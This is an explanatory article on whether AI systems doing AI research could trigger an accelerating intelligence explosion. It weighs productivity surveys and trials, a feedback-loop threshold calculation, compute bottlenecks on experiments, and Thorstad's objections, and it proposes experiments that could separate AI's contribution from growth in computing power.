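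The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing per day in February 2026 and about $600 per day in late August, according to an OpenAI chart described by the programmer Willison (2026). Most of the increase came after late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it measures how much work they give the agents, not how much they gain from it.

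There is also some evidence that better AI can take over harder parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic had Claude and human researchers make the same research decisions. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

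### Whether research has become faster

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes coding eight times as fast. A project that took 16 weeks then takes 9, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 8 weeks.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The AI systems they used are now out of date, but their misjudgment is a reason to be careful with more recent figures, most of which come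 from surveys.

In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in a survey that the company published with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both surveys, think the fourfold figure is very likely too high but take the upward trend seriously.

The evidence on the pace of AI research itself is thinner. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But a speed-up of 30 or 50 percent, though short of a doubling, would still strengthen the loop.

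METR's longer record does show faster progress. The length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. AI systems can't have caused much of this acceleration, because they did little research in 2023 and 2024. Companies were also hiring more researchers and buying far more computing power in those years.

### Whether the present loop is strong enough

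Cunningham and colleagues combine the links in a rough calculation. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. In past data, making software 1 percent more efficient raised a model's score by about 0.065 points. With a return of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index increases research effort by about 15 percent.

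Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual increase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 percent. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

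This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. METR's survey implies that each point added only 2 to 4 percent. But if Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89 for language models is right, the threshold drops to about 8 percent per point, and the 9 percent implied by the fourfold figure would just exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

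In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote the paper describe the calculation as "very loose". They consider the effect of better AI on how fast algorithms improve the most uncertain part of the loop. They also say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

If the loop did cross the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. Progress would then be fast until the agents had found the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A second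 tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5.

### Growing computing power as the rival cause

Companies have increased the computing power they use to train AI models four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth explains much of the progress without any help from AI researchers. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and that more computing power accounts for the rest.

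Even the 46 percent may depend on computing power. Many of the better algorithms help mainly when models are large, so they might have achieved much less if models had stayed the same size. Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, because they test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of its models.

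Experiments could therefore become the bottleneck if AI greatly increased the number of researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. They estimated staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, computing power and researchers can replace each other.

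By this measure, computing power and employees could substitute for each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so when the relative price of computing power halved, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. With an elasticity above 1, a fixed supply of computing power need not prevent an explosion, and whether one occurs depends on the return to research effort.

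But the models had also grown enormously. If a company has ten times as much computing power and its models take ten times as much to train, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of full-size experiments it could run, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if human researchers could have produced one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

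The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong number would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but they warn that the estimate for full-size experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

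Much depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that further research might improve these methods. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it gives only a one-time increase in the number of experiments researchers can run with the same computing power. To keep up with a growing AI workforce, researchers would have to get useful results from smaller and smaller experiments.

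Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out this bottleneck. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for their experiments. His 49 percent would be lower if experiments limited progress.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that such rapid growth would last. He argues that sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law.

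Defenders of the explosion can reply that the return to research effort already accounts for falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a given area of chip doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The return was therefore nearly 5, even though research productivity fell steeply. This would have been far above the threshold if chips had done the research and denser chips had done proportionally more of it. But people did the research, and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of engineers. Similarly, a new drug can't do drug research. AI may be different because AI systems can increasingly do AI research, so falling research productivity in other fields doesn't rule out an explosion.

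Thorstad's demand for evidence that the growth would last is harder to meet. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no bottlenecks appeared. Some of this speed-up could come from a sudden increase in the workforce. They estimate that one company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

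The loop alone would take much longer to have this effect if the return were close to 1. For its percentage growth rate to rise tenfold, software would have to become a million times as efficient at a return of 1.2, but only about 130 times as efficient at a return of 1.9. Estimates from past data can't show that the return would stay constant over such a range, and some improvements have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

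### An observation that would separate the causes

As long as AI improves while research staff and computing power grow, their effects are hard to separate. The clearest evidence would come from a period in which computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing while AI continued to do more of the research. If the loop were strong enough to sustain itself, software efficiency would grow by an increasing percentage each year. Progress would instead slow soon after computing power stopped growing if that growth were the main cause. If algorithms account for 46 percent of recent progress, as estimated, the length of task that AI can complete would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The slowdown would be greater if better algorithms also depend on larger models.

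A natural experiment close to this could occur if local opposition or electricity shortages held back computing power for several years. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The experiment would be imperfect, because companies would also have less computing power for running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

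AI companies could get an answer sooner with a randomized trial. They could give similar research teams the same computing power for experiments but different generations of AI, then compare how much each team reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score. This would measure how much research effort a more capable AI adds, which Cunningham and colleagues had to infer from a staff survey. They propose similar experiments that randomly vary each team's labour and computing power, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make the experiments cheaper.
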